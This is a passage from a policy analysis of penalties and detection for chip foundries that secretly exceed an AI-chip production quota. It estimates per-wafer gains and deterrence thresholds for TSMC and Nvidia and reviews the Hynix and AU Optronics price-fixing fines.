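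Arlen and Kornhauser do not support making senior managers criminally liable for every offence by their staff. No single manager controls everything that leads to a crime, so even a careful one would risk conviction. Managers would protect themselves by spending too much of the shareholders' money on prevention, which in a foundry might mean producing well below the quota. They would also demand higher pay for the risk. Arlen and Kornhauser prefer expanding the rewards for employees who report crimes to the government.

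### Foundries with a state behind them

A fine on a state-owned foundry may just move money within the state. If the foundry pays $4 billion to the treasury, the state gains $4 billion in revenue and owns a foundry worth $4 billion less. The state may then return the money as a subsidy or a cheap loan so that the foundry can keep investing.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the expectation of such help a soft budget constraint. He was describing state enterprises in socialist economies, whose managers paid little attention to costs because they expected the government to cover their losses. A fine is one more cost of this kind. With r for the share of the fine that managers expect the state to make good, the deterrence condition becomes

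p × (1 − r) × F ≥ G.

If a violation would earn a chipmaker $1 billion and has a 50 percent chance of being punished, a $2 billion fine is enough to deter it when managers expect no help from the state. If they expect the state to cover three-quarters of the fine, it has to be $8 billion. If they expect the state to cover all of it, no fine is large enough.

Private foundries can also have soft budgets if governments consider them too important to fail. Coffee remarked that a society willing to bail out Chrysler to save jobs would be inconsistent if it fined Ford so heavily that plants closed. Chip plants matter to governments for security as well as jobs. China's SMIC has state investors, and the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in 2025.

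A fine can still have some effect on a state-owned chipmaker, because ministries compete for money and the one in charge of a foundry may resent losing $4 billion to the finance ministry. A fine paid to another country or an international body would take the money out of the state altogether, but the state's government would have to agree to pay. If the government ordered the covert run, the measures against states in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are more relevant than any fine on the company.

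Some penalties work even on a foundry that cannot pay a fine, or whose owner will always pay it. Prison takes away managers' freedom, which the company's money cannot replace. Exclusion from government contracts removes future orders, so it can hurt a company that has no cash today. A regulator can reduce a foundry's future quota without collecting anything from it. If suppliers such as ASML stopped servicing a plant's machines, the plant's output would fall no matter how little money its owner had.

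### Taking back the profit and the chips

Disgorgement, an order to hand over the profit of a violation, is most useful where the law caps fines, because the cap does not apply to it. If a court imposes both, the deterrence condition becomes

p × (F + G) ≥ G.

In an earlier example, a foundry gained $4.5 billion and the turnover cap limited its fine to $6 billion. The fine alone would deter it only if the chance of punishment was at least 75 percent. If the foundry also had to disgorge its gain, it would risk losing $10.5 billion, and a 43 percent chance would be enough to deter it.

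On its own, disgorgement deters only if punishment is certain, since a violator who is caught ends up no worse off than before and one who isn't caught keeps the gain. By the time prosecutors have proved the gain, the company may have paid it out as dividends. Disgorgement also adds little to a fine if the company is short of money, since both draw on the same assets.

Seizing the chips can deter a foundry even if it has no money to pay a fine. The covert chip in the running example costs $5,000 to make and sells for $20,000. If inspectors seize it before the sale, the foundry loses the $5,000 and never earns its $15,000 profit. A 75 percent chance of seizure would make the run unprofitable without any fine.

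The threat of seizing chips after a sale lowers the price buyers will pay. A buyer who sees a 40 percent chance of losing a $20,000 chip before using it will pay at most $12,000. The foundry's gain per chip then falls from $15,000 to $7,000. If the chance of punishment is 25 percent, the fine needed to deter the sale falls from $60,000 per chip to $28,000. Unlike a fine, seizure also takes the chips out of use, which is the purpose of the quota.

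The main objection to seizing chips is that inspectors cannot easily take them from a rival government's data centre. A chip seized after three years has already done much of its computing. Seizure would also penalise some buyers who acted in good faith. Scher and colleagues propose tracking every new chip, which would reduce this last problem because buyers could check whether a chip was legal before paying for it.

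### Money posted in advance

A government can also require the foundry to post a bond before it issues a licence. The bond is a cash deposit, which the foundry loses if it breaks the quota. Shareholders and secured lenders cannot take the deposit, and the foundry cannot move it during an appeal, as the German sausage makers did with their assets. If a covert run would earn $2 billion and the chance of punishment is 50 percent, a $4 billion bond cancels the expected gain, even if the foundry has no other assets left by the time of the judgment.

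There is evidence from the oil and gas industry that such requirements change behaviour. Operators are supposed to plug their old wells, but some go bankrupt first and leave the job to the state. Under Section 91.104 of the Texas Natural Resources Code, operators can meet the state's requirement with a bond (an insurer's promise to pay the state if the operator does not), a letter of credit or a cash deposit. The American Economic Association describes a 2001 Texas law that made drillers buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers set each driller's premium according to its safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage.

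Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's administrative records to compare how small and large drillers responded to the law. If small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to escape the cost of accidents, they should have changed the most. Small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. High-cost production also fell, some of which may have done more harm than it was worth.

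The required bonds were small. *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, a lawyer's guide to the Texas rules by McFarland, lists $25,000 for an operator with up to ten wells, which is $2,500 per well for an operator with ten. These amounts were last revised in 1991. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the insurers, who charged risky operators more and could presumably refuse the worst ones.

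The result is most relevant to new chipmakers and joint ventures with little money of their own. TSMC is more like the large drillers, which already had plenty to lose. Drillers' failures also often result from neglect, while a covert production run is deliberate, so the study cannot show how large a bond would stop one.

The main objection to bonds is that governments set them too low. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bond amounts in 13 American states with what their agencies had spent on plugging abandoned wells. In 11 of them, the required bonds would not cover the average cost. The campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) reports that an operator on federal land can cover all its wells in a state with a minimum bond of $500,000. The group puts the average clean-up cost at $71,000 per well, so the minimum bond would pay for about seven. Congress has set aside about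 $4.7 billion of public money for cleaning up abandoned wells.

Chipmakers would probably press for low bonds too. If a $4 billion bond earned 4 percent a year and the chipmaker could earn 9 percent by investing the money elsewhere, posting the bond would cost it $200 million a year even if it never broke the quota. A government could lower that cost by paying more interest, which would be better than accepting a bond too small to deter violations.

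### Minimum assets and insurance

Instead of holding a deposit, a government could require every licensed chipmaker to own a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) models such a rule for people whose activities might cause accidents. The rule keeps out those with the fewest assets to lose, who would take the least care. But it also excludes some people whose activities would do more good than harm, so the best minimum in the model is lower than the harm an accident would cause.

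A quota law could require a plant's owner to have assets, after debts, at least equal to the deterrent fine before it gets a licence. If the largest production run a plant could hide would earn $3 billion and the chance of punishment is 30 percent, its owner would need $10 billion. TSMC would easily qualify, but a new foundry might not, so the rule would protect TSMC from competition. Shavell notes that companies can raise capital to meet such a requirement, which makes a high one less harmful. Regulators would have to keep checking the owner's assets, because it could take the money out once it had the licence.

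Compulsory insurance makes people with few assets pay for more of the risk they create. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. An insurer that can see how careful its customers are will charge careful ones less. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves the customer $500 on the premium, but would save an uninsured person only $100.

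If the insurer cannot see how careful its customers are, insurance makes them less careful, because the premium stays the same whatever they do and they have less of their own money at stake. Shavell found that a minimum asset requirement may then be the better rule.

A foundry insured against quota fines could deliberately exceed its quota, keep the gain from the covert run and leave the insurer to pay. Insurers may refuse to cover deliberate crime, and Shavell notes that companies cannot buy insurance against criminal fines and certain civil penalties. An insurer's bond of the kind used in Texas partly avoids this problem, because the insurer can usually reclaim from the company whatever it pays the state. The insurer still loses money if the company is bankrupt, and few insurers would risk $10 billion on a foundry keeping to its quota.

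### Lenders and buyers

The law can also make others, such as the foundry's parent company, lenders and customers, pay what the foundry cannot. Suppose the deterrent fine is $10 billion and the foundry has only $6 billion to lose. If its bank is liable for the other $4 billion, the bank has a strong reason to put its own auditors in the plant as a condition of the loan. Shavell finds that extending liability in this way works best when the liable party can see what the offender is doing.

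A bank that cannot see inside the plant will charge more for the loan. If it thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay the $4 billion, it will add about $40 million a year. An honest foundry pays this too, which leaves it with less to lose if it cheats. Shavell cites work by Pitchford showing that, for this reason, lenders should often be liable for only part of the harm. Lenders may also reduce their own capital to limit what they could lose.

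Buyers may be better placed than banks to notice a violation. Nvidia orders the wafers and sells the finished chips, so it should know if a foundry delivers more than the quota allows. A cloud company buying 50,000 chips could ask for proof that they were legal. Making large buyers liable would add their wealth to the foundry's as a source of payment for penalties, and would reduce demand for covert chips. But customers could knowingly buy such chips through shell companies with no assets, which would also be judgment-proof.

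### A fine paid in shares

Coffee's own proposal for very large penalties is an equity fine, which a company pays in new shares instead of cash. The court orders the company to issue the shares to a fund for victims of crime, which later sells them. In Coffee's 2022 example, a company worth $20 billion is fined $4 billion, so the fund must end up with 20 percent of its shares. If there were 800 million shares worth $25 each, the company would have to issue 200 million more. The old shareholders would then own the other 80 percent, worth $16 billion. Issuing only 160 million shares, worth $4 billion at the old price, would give the fund a sixth of the company, worth about $3.3 billion.

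Because an equity fine is paid in new shares, the company keeps its cash. It can go on paying its workers and lenders and has less reason to raise prices, so judges might be willing to impose larger fines. An equity fine also reaches more of the company's wealth, because the market value of its shares includes the future profits investors expect. A foundry with $30 billion in cash and a market value of $200 billion might struggle to pay a $40 billion fine in cash, but it could issue shares worth that much in a day. Coffee hoped that equity fines would get around the deterrence trap, but even they cannot take more than the company is worth.

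In 1981 Coffee expected managers to fear an equity fine too, because it would reduce the value of their share options and a buyer could use the fund's large block of shares to start a hostile takeover. He suggested raising the fine with each conviction within a set period, for example from 1 percent of the shares to 5 percent and then 20 percent.

One objection to an equity fine is that it falls entirely on shareholders, most of whom will have known nothing about the crime. Coffee answers that institutions now own over 70 percent of the shares in large American companies and can replace directors. But he admits they have little reason to watch any one company closely. State Street, for example, is one of the three largest American asset managers and holds about 10,000 stocks.

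Coffee also expected opponents to call the idea "creeping nationalization". This is probably the most serious objection for a chipmaker, since few governments would accept a foreign fund owning a fifth of their leading foundry. Shares without votes would be easier to accept, but they would be no use to a takeover bidder, so managers would have less to fear. If the state already owned the whole foundry, the new shares would only pass from one public body to another. Scotland and Australia have studied fines paid in shares and drafted legislation, but the United States has taken no step towards them.

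## What a covert wafer run could earn and how likely detection must be

The four positions on fines differ partly on how much a covert wafer run would earn compared with the risk of punishment. Published estimates of chip prices and manufacturing costs allow a rough calculation. Nvidia's B300 is a suitable example because it made up most of Nvidia's AI chip sales by late 2025. Nvidia has since started shipping its successor, Rubin, but the B300's costs are better documented.

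### From one wafer to 15 accelerators

A factory cuts each printed wafer into separate pieces of silicon called dies. According to the research group Epoch AI, the B200, the B300's immediate predecessor, uses two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Assume that the B300's dies are the same size. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

N = π × d² / (4 × S) − π × d / √(2 × S),

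where d is the wafer's usable diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, with about 3 millimetres lost all the way round, so d is 294 millimetres. The formula gives 85 − 23, or 62 dies.

Epoch AI estimates that 40 to 70 percent of those dies work, most likely 60 percent, which leaves 37 dies, or enough for 18 accelerators. Between 65 and 95 percent of accelerators survive packaging, and at the midpoint of 80 percent a wafer yields about 15 finished accelerators. That is far fewer than the 50 chips per wafer in the earlier invented example, because each accelerator needs two very large dies.

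Epoch AI estimates that a wafer made with this process costs a customer about $18,500, which is roughly $1,200 per finished accelerator. The B300 also needs 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which costs $4,320 at $15 per gigabyte. The memory in a failed package is lost, so the memory cost per working accelerator is closer to $5,400. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives a packaging cost of $1,100 for the B200. Packaging a B300 costs 25 to 40 percent more, or about $1,400. Adding a generous $1,000 for the circuit board, power supply and testing brings the total to $9,000.

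Nvidia mostly sells the B300 in systems that pair two of them with a central processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earns $38,000 to $49,000 per B300 from these systems. A price of $40,000 is near the low end of that range, which allows for some of that revenue coming from the other hardware. Buyers of complete servers pay more. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a typical asking price of about $68,000 per B300, but that includes the rest of the server and the reseller's margin, and buyers often pay less than the asking price.

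At a sale price of $40,000, the gain is $31,000 per accelerator and about $465,000 per wafer. The gain is 78 percent of the price, close to the three-quarters in the earlier examples.

The result depends heavily on the yields. With the worst yields in Epoch AI's ranges and a price of $38,000, a wafer brings about $210,000. With the best yields and a price of $49,000, it brings about $850,000. Neither extreme is likely, since all the assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction, but an estimate of the gain could easily be off by a third.

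### The price under a quota

How far a quota would raise the price depends on how strict it was, and nobody has tried one. The best available comparison is China, where American export rules make the B300 illegal to sell. In April 2026 a B300 server cost about $1 million there, compared with a US list price of around $550,000, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026), which cited Reuters. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a fairly strict quota would double today's price.

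The Chinese price had been about 4 million yuan in late 2025, a little over half of its level in April. It rose after American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. Other smugglers were apparently scared off, and supply dried up. Catching one violator therefore made the trade more profitable for anyone still willing to take the risk. Part of the Chinese price pays smugglers for that risk, so a foundry may not be able to charge as much.

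The table gives the gain from runs of three sizes, assuming the extra chips do not lower the price and production costs stay the same.

| Wafers | Accelerators | Gain at $40,000 each | Gain at $80,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15,000 | $0.47 billion | $1.07 billion |
| 5,000 | 75,000 | $2.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 20,000 | 300,000 | $9.3 billion | $21.3 billion |

The price assumption is weakest for the largest run. The Institute for Progress's estimate of US production in 2026 is equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, so 300,000 more would add about 4 percent. If a quota had cut production to 2 million, the same 300,000 would add 15 percent, and the seller would probably have to accept less than $80,000 each.

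The largest covert run, 20,000 wafers, would be less than 1 percent of TSMC's estimated 2025 output from the family of processes that includes the B300's. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for that family add up to about 2.2 million wafers for the year.

### Who would collect the money

TSMC would get very little of this gain if it sold covert wafers at its normal price. It would receive $18,500 for each wafer and about $21,000 for packaging the 15 accelerators. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If covert work earned the same margin, TSMC would make about $26,000 per wafer, or 6 percent of the gain at today's price.

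That may be a little low, because production costs include wear on machines that TSMC would own anyway. But even if the extra work cost nothing, TSMC would get only $39,500 per wafer. If its plants were already full, a covert AI wafer would replace a legal phone wafer that earned a similar profit. A quota would make spare capacity more likely, since it would idle some of the lines that now make AI chips.

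Nvidia normally keeps most of what its chips sell for. When a B300 sells for $40,000, TSMC receives about $2,600, the memory maker $5,400, other suppliers up to $1,000, and Nvidia the remaining $31,000. Nvidia pays its engineers out of that, but it would employ them whether or not it sold the covert chips, so nearly all of the $31,000 on each covert chip would be extra profit.

A secret agreement in which Nvidia pays TSMC much more per wafer than usual seems more plausible than TSMC trying to keep the whole gain by selling the accelerators itself. TSMC already has Nvidia's design and does the packaging, but it would still need high-bandwidth memory and a buyer who could run the chips without Nvidia's support and was willing to keep quiet. Nvidia would also lose sales to these copies, so it would have a strong reason to report them.

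The memory maker might demand a share too. *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* (Zafar, 2026) reports the investment firm Bernstein's forecast that the newest high-bandwidth memory will cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027. Earlier cost estimates for Nvidia's Rubin systems implied a price of about $16.60. If the B300's memory rose from $15 to $53 per gigabyte, each accelerator would cost about $13,700 more to make, and the memory maker would take 44 percent of the $31,000 gain. Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the increase on to its customers, so the buyers might pay for most of it.

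Bernstein's figures also suggest that a covert run of Rubin chips would be worth more. According to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, the firm prices a Rubin processor at about $55,000 and separately lists about $15,000 of memory for each one.

How the gain is divided affects deterrence because each company compares its own share with its own fine. A fine too small to deter a company that keeps the whole $465,000 per wafer may easily deter one that keeps $26,000.

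### What TSMC and Nvidia could pay

TSMC and Nvidia could both pay a very large fine. TSMC earned revenue of $46.7 billion and net profit of NT$763 billion (about $24 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. It held $98 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026.

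A fine capped at 10 percent of yearly turnover, like the EU's, would take only a small part of that wealth. TSMC's 2025 revenue was $122 billion, so its largest possible fine would be $12.2 billion, less than seven weeks of profit at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

The cap is rising quickly. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $40.2 billion for the second quarter, 12 percent more than in the first, which implies $35.9 billion for the first. Adding the third quarter's revenue and the midpoint of the company's forecast for the fourth gives about $176 billion for 2026, which would put the cap at $17.6 billion. But a boom in AI chips large enough to raise the cap by almost half would probably raise the value of covert chips too.

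Nvidia's cap would be about three times TSMC's cap based on 2025 revenue. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter that ends in January 2027. Revenue for that quarter and the two before it would total $342 billion, so the cap for the full financial year would be more than $34 billion. Nvidia would normally collect most of the gain, but a quota law written only for manufacturers might not let a court fine it at all.

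### The lowest chance of punishment that deters

A fine deters only if the chance of punishment is at least G / F, the gain divided by the fine. If TSMC kept the whole gain and faced a fine of $12.2 billion, deterring it would take a 25 percent chance of punishment for a gain of $3 billion and an 82 percent chance for $10 billion. Even certain punishment would not deter it if the gain were above $12.2 billion. If the court also ordered disgorgement, the threshold would fall to G / (F + G), which is 20 percent for a gain of $3 billion and 45 percent for $10 billion. Disgorgement lowers the threshold much more for a large run than for a small one because the amount it takes grows with the gain, while the fine is capped.

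| Covert run | Gain | Fine alone | Fine and disgorgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 wafers, today's price | $0.47 billion | 4% | 4% |
| 1,000 wafers, double price | $1.07 billion | 9% | 8% |
| 5,000 wafers, today's price | $2.3 billion | 19% | 16% |
| 5,000 wafers, double price | $5.3 billion | 44% | 30% |
| 20,000 wafers, today's price | $9.3 billion | 76% | 43% |
| 20,000 wafers, double price | $21.3 billion | No chance is enough | 64% |

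These thresholds assume that a court would impose the maximum fine even for the smallest run. If it imposed only a tenth of the maximum for 1,000 wafers, the chance of punishment would have to be at least 38 percent for the fine alone to deter that run at today's price.

Using TSMC's expected revenue for 2026 lowers the thresholds but does not change the result. The fine alone would deter a run of 20,000 wafers at today's price if the chance of punishment were at least 53 percent. At double the price, the gain would still exceed the cap.

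If TSMC received only its normal share of the gain, it would make about $525 million on 20,000 wafers at $26,000 each, and a 4 percent chance of paying $12.2 billion would be enough to deter it. TSMC would therefore take part only if somebody paid it far more than its normal price.

Suppose the chance of punishment is 30 percent and Nvidia has to compensate TSMC for the risk. Because the fine is capped, TSMC's expected fine is $3.7 billion whatever the size of the run. Spread over 5,000 wafers, that is about $730,000 per wafer, more than the whole gain per wafer at today's price. Spread over 20,000, it is about $180,000, which still leaves Nvidia most of the gain, so companies that conspire at all have a reason to make the run large.

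A law that can fine every participant raises the fee. Because the companies can divide the gain however they like, deterrence depends on their total gain compared with their total fines. If courts could impose $12.2 billion on TSMC and $34.2 billion on Nvidia, the fines alone would deter the $21.3 billion run once the chance of punishment reached 46 percent. If only TSMC were liable, its fine would be too small to deter the run even if punishment were certain. Fining the memory maker as well would lower the 46 percent threshold further. This is a stronger reason to include Nvidia in a quota law than any doubt about TSMC's ability to pay.

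### How often authorities catch cartels

No one has measured how often inspectors would discover a covert wafer run. The nearest evidence comes from price-fixing. The standard estimate is from *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (1991), in which the economists Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard studied 184 cartels that US federal authorities prosecuted between 1961 and 1988. They concluded that a cartel's chance of being caught in a given year was at most 13 to 17 percent.

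They inferred the detection rate from how long the cartels lasted. If authorities catch 15 percent of surviving cartels each year, the average cartel lasts between six and seven years before discovery. Shorter lives imply a higher detection rate.

The method misses undiscovered cartels because they leave no record of how long they lasted. Suppose there are 100 cartels, of which 40 are careless and have a 15 percent chance of being caught each year, while 60 are so well hidden that nobody ever finds them. A researcher who sees only the caught cartels will estimate a rate of 15 percent, but the true rate in the first year is 6 percent. Bryant and Eckard's figure is therefore an upper limit, and it may be a poor guide to the chance of catching a foundry that plans its concealment carefully.

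Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal applied a similar method to European cartels in 2008 and found a yearly detection rate of about 13 percent. Their sample has the same weakness. Peter Ormosi tried to get around it in *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2014) by borrowing a technique from ecologists, who catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many of the next catch are already marked. If few are, the population must be much larger than either catch. Ormosi treated companies that European authorities had caught more than once as the marked animals, and concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of cartel participants. A convicted company may behave differently or attract more attention than others, which is a problem for this method, but it is reassuring that such a different approach gives a similarly low number.

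At a 15 percent chance of punishment, a fine of $12.2 billion would deter TSMC from any run that gained it less than $1.8 billion. A run would gain that much with about 3,900 wafers at today's price, or 1,700 at twice the price. Even with disgorgement, the fine would not deter a run of 5,000 wafers.

The chance of being caught grows the longer a violation continues. At 15 percent a year, it reaches 39 percent after three years and 56 percent after five. If TSMC made 5,000 covert wafers a year for four years, for a total gain of $9.3 billion at today's price, its chance of being caught at some point would be 48 percent, well below the 76 percent needed for the fine alone to deter it. A yearly chance of 30 percent would bring the total to 76 percent, just enough. The required chance is somewhat lower in practice, because early discovery would also cut the gain short.

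All these figures are for detection alone, so the chance of punishment, p, would be lower still.

### Why a chip plant may be easier to watch

Unlike a cartel, which can consist of a few private conversations, a covert wafer run requires moving thousands of wafers through a plant that inspectors already know about. The memory and packaging would probably be harder to hide than the wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 10 percent of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025, but about 87 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity for such chips and 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory.

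A run of 20,000 wafers would be less than 1 percent of TSMC's output from the relevant processes, as calculated above. The memory it needs, including memory lost in failed packages, would cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices, nearly 5 percent of that year's $35 billion world market. The run would also use roughly 3 to 4 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity, if each packaging wafer holds 12 to 15 accelerators. An inspector who compared memory deliveries with legal output would be much more likely to notice the run than one who only counted wafers.

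Random checks would also make large runs riskier than small ones. Plants usually move wafers in batches of 25, so a run of 1,000 wafers is 40 batches and a run of 20,000 is 800. Suppose inspectors test a random 1 percent of all batches, the foundry cannot predict which, and a test always reveals whether the wafers carry AI chips. With n covert batches, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^n.

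The chance of detection is 33 percent for 1,000 wafers, 87 percent for 5,000 and almost 100 percent for 20,000. If courts always punished the foundry, these chances would be high enough for a $12.2 billion fine to deter every run in the table except the last. Disgorgement would deter that one too.

If the tests are easy to fool and only one in ten exposes a covert batch, the chances of detection fall to 4, 18 and 55 percent, from the smallest run to the largest. At today's price, the fine alone would then barely deter the smallest run and would not deter the other two. The example supports Wils's argument that larger violations are easier to detect, but it also shows that the chance of detection may rise more slowly than the gain.

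A finished accelerator also remains evidence for years. A cartel leaves documents and memories when it ends, but covert chips keep running in a data centre, where an inspector or a disgruntled employee may find them. Scher and colleagues propose tracking legal chips, which would make covert ones stand out.

The money would be hard to hide as well, at least for TSMC. Selling 300,000 accelerators at $40,000 each would bring in $12 billion, a tenth of its revenue in 2025. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators accounted for a high-teens percentage of its revenue, or very roughly $22 billion. The covert sales would be more than half as large as that legal business, so its auditors could hardly miss them. Nvidia could hide $12 billion more easily among data-centre sales of $107.6 billion in a single quarter.

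### Why it may be harder

A foundry acting alone has no fellow conspirators who could confess in return for immunity, as cartel members do.

If the quota counts chips instead of wafers, a foundry could also cheat by exploiting the normal uncertainty about yields. It could report that 55 percent of its dies work when the true share is 60 percent, and keep the unreported dies, about three per wafer. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia used about 280,000 advanced wafers in 2025. If they all carried dies like the B300's, the false yield would hide enough dies for about 350,000 accelerators, more than a covert run of 20,000 wafers would produce. A quota on wafers would make underreporting yields pointless, because the foundry could legally use every working die from its permitted wafers. But it would also let total output grow as yields improved.

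The Supermicro case suggests how far people might go to deceive inspectors. According to the indictment, the defendants used heat guns to swap serial numbers and showed government auditors replicas of servers that had already gone abroad. Two of the three have pleaded not guilty and the third is a fugitive. The alleged scheme had supposedly grown to $2.5 billion by the time prosecutors found it. We can infer as little about the chance of detection from this case as from one convicted cartel, since nobody knows how many similar schemes remain hidden.

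Politics could also lower the chance of punishment, even if inspectors did their job well. A government that had reluctantly agreed to a quota might prefer not to prosecute its most important company. Evidence from a foreign intelligence agency may convince ministers but be unusable in court. Any case against TSMC would be heard in Taiwan, which would not be a formal party to the draft treaty.

A chance of punishment above 50 percent seems achievable for a large run if inspectors can compare wafers, packaging and memory, and if the foundry's government wants to prosecute. That is several times higher than the estimates for cartels. Without access to the memory makers' records, or with a reluctant government, the chance may well be lower than the cartel estimates. It therefore depends more on the terms of the inspection agreement than on any schedule of fines a legislature could write.

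### Which limit binds for which company

A 10 percent cap would limit a fine on TSMC long before the company's ability to pay did. Its cash and securities of $98 billion were about eight times the cap. If the law allowed a $98 billion fine and courts imposed it, a 22 percent chance of punishment would be enough to deter the $21.3 billion run. The cap would also be the tighter limit for Nvidia, whose profit in one quarter was nearly twice its cap. Neither company is judgment-proof in the ordinary sense for any run in the table, unless the chance of punishment is very low.

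A company with a single plant is in a different position. The earlier joint venture, for example, owns a plant worth $20 billion and owes secured lenders $14 billion. If it has yearly sales of $5 billion and the law counts only its own sales, the fine is capped at $500 million. Deterring a run of 1,000 wafers at today's price would then require a 93 percent chance of punishment. At twice the price, the gain would exceed the cap, so even certain punishment would not deter the run. Adding disgorgement would lower the required chance to 48 percent at today's price and 68 percent at twice that price, provided the gain could still be collected.

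Removing the cap would help because the joint venture still has $6 billion to lose. A fine of that size would deter a run of 1,000 wafers at twice today's price if the chance of punishment were at least 18 percent. For a run of 5,000 wafers, the chance would have to be at least 89 percent, and even certain punishment would not deter a run of 20,000. The judgment-proof problem therefore arises at much smaller runs than it does for TSMC.

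If the owners used more secured debt to take out all but $400 million, the joint venture could not pay a fine as large as the cap, and raising the cap would achieve nothing. A government would then need to hold the owners liable, require a bond or impose non-monetary penalties.

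## What authorities and courts have made firms pay

The thresholds for TSMC rest on the assumption that a court would impose the largest fine the law allowed. In two well-documented American price-fixing cases against makers of chips and displays, the fines were well below the maximum. In one, prosecutors accepted that a company could not pay the recommended fine, even though it had returned to profit. In the other, a judge imposed half of the legal maximum.

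### Hynix and the inability to pay

The Korean memory maker Hynix, now SK Hynix, fixed prices with its competitors from April 1999 to June 2002, overcharging customers including Dell, Apple and IBM. The Department of Justice's *Korean Company--Hynix--Agrees to Plead Guilty to Price Fixing* (2005) announced a $185 million fine, then the third-largest in American criminal antitrust history. The ordinary maximum at the time of the offence was $10 million, so the fine depended on a statute that allows fines of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime.

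In *United States v. Hynix Semiconductor, Inc*, Mutchnik and Casamassima (2005) compared Hynix's fine with the one that federal sentencing guidelines recommended. Both were defence lawyers who had worked for another company in the same investigation. The guidelines multiply 20 percent of affected sales by a factor that reflects how blameworthy the company is. For Hynix, 20 percent of $839 million was $168 million, and a factor of 1.6 gave a guideline minimum of $268.5 million. The lawyers estimated that the third company to cooperate would normally get 25 percent off, which would have left $201 million. Hynix was fined $185 million, $16 million less than that.

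Hynix also got generous payment terms, with $10 million due at first and five years to pay the rest without interest. If it paid the other $175 million in five equal yearly instalments, the whole fine had a present value of about $162 million at an interest rate of 5 percent.

The official reason for the low fine was that Hynix could not pay more. Under section 8C3.3 of the guidelines, a court must reduce a fine that would prevent a company from compensating its victims. It may also reduce the fine if the company cannot pay the minimum and is unlikely to become able to, even in reasonable instalments. This second reduction must be no larger than necessary to avoid seriously threatening the company's survival.

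Courts have applied this rule strictly. One federal appeals court put the burden of proof on the company. Another held, in a case against Eureka Laboratories, that a judge may fine a company into bankruptcy as long as its victims still get their compensation.

Mutchnik and Casamassima doubted that Hynix met the test. It would have met it in 2002, when its creditors controlled it, a sale to its rival Micron failed and it needed a $4 billion rescue. But it made an operating profit of about $420 million in the last quarter of 2004 and $320 million in the next quarter. It was paying off its creditors a year early and spending $250 million on a new factory in China. Hynix assured investors that the fine would not hurt its profits.

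The two lawyers suspected that $185 million was the figure both sides could agree on. Attributing the reduction to inability to pay would have let prosecutors avoid granting a larger discount for cooperation, which later defendants would also have demanded. This is a guess, because the prosecutors never explained their reasoning. But the company was not judgment-proof, since it earned more than twice its fine in a single quarter.

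The discount weakened the deterrent. If Hynix gained 10 percent, as the guidelines assume, it made $84 million from price-fixing. A fine of $185 million cancels that gain only if the chance of punishment is at least 45 percent, compared with 31 percent for the guideline minimum. The American Antitrust Institute (2013) argued that newer evidence showed the 10 percent assumption to be much too low. If Hynix gained 20 percent, the thresholds would be 91 percent for the actual fine and 62 percent for the guideline minimum.

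Mutchnik and Casamassima advised other defence lawyers to search their clients' loan agreements and cash-flow forecasts for even a marginal claim of inability to pay. A foundry that had borrowed heavily against its plants would have a strong claim. A quota law could deny a company the discount on its fine if it had paid large sums to shareholders since the violation began, and let it pay in instalments with interest instead.

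### AU Optronics and half of the maximum

AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of liquid-crystal displays, was the only member of the display cartel to go to trial. In March 2012 a jury convicted the company and two of its executives. The jury also found that the whole cartel had gained at least $500 million, which allowed a fine of up to $1 billion. The court fined the company $500 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Taiwan-Based AU Optronics Corporation Sentenced to Pay $500 Million Criminal Fine*.

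Prosecutors asked the court to fine AU Optronics the full $1 billion. The Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2012) calculated a guideline range of $936 million to $1.872 billion. At the guidelines' highest multipliers, 2 and 4, that range implies affected sales of about $2.34 billion. The company wanted to pay no more than $100 million, or at most $285 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2012) records that the probation officer, who advises the judge on sentencing, recommended $500 million.

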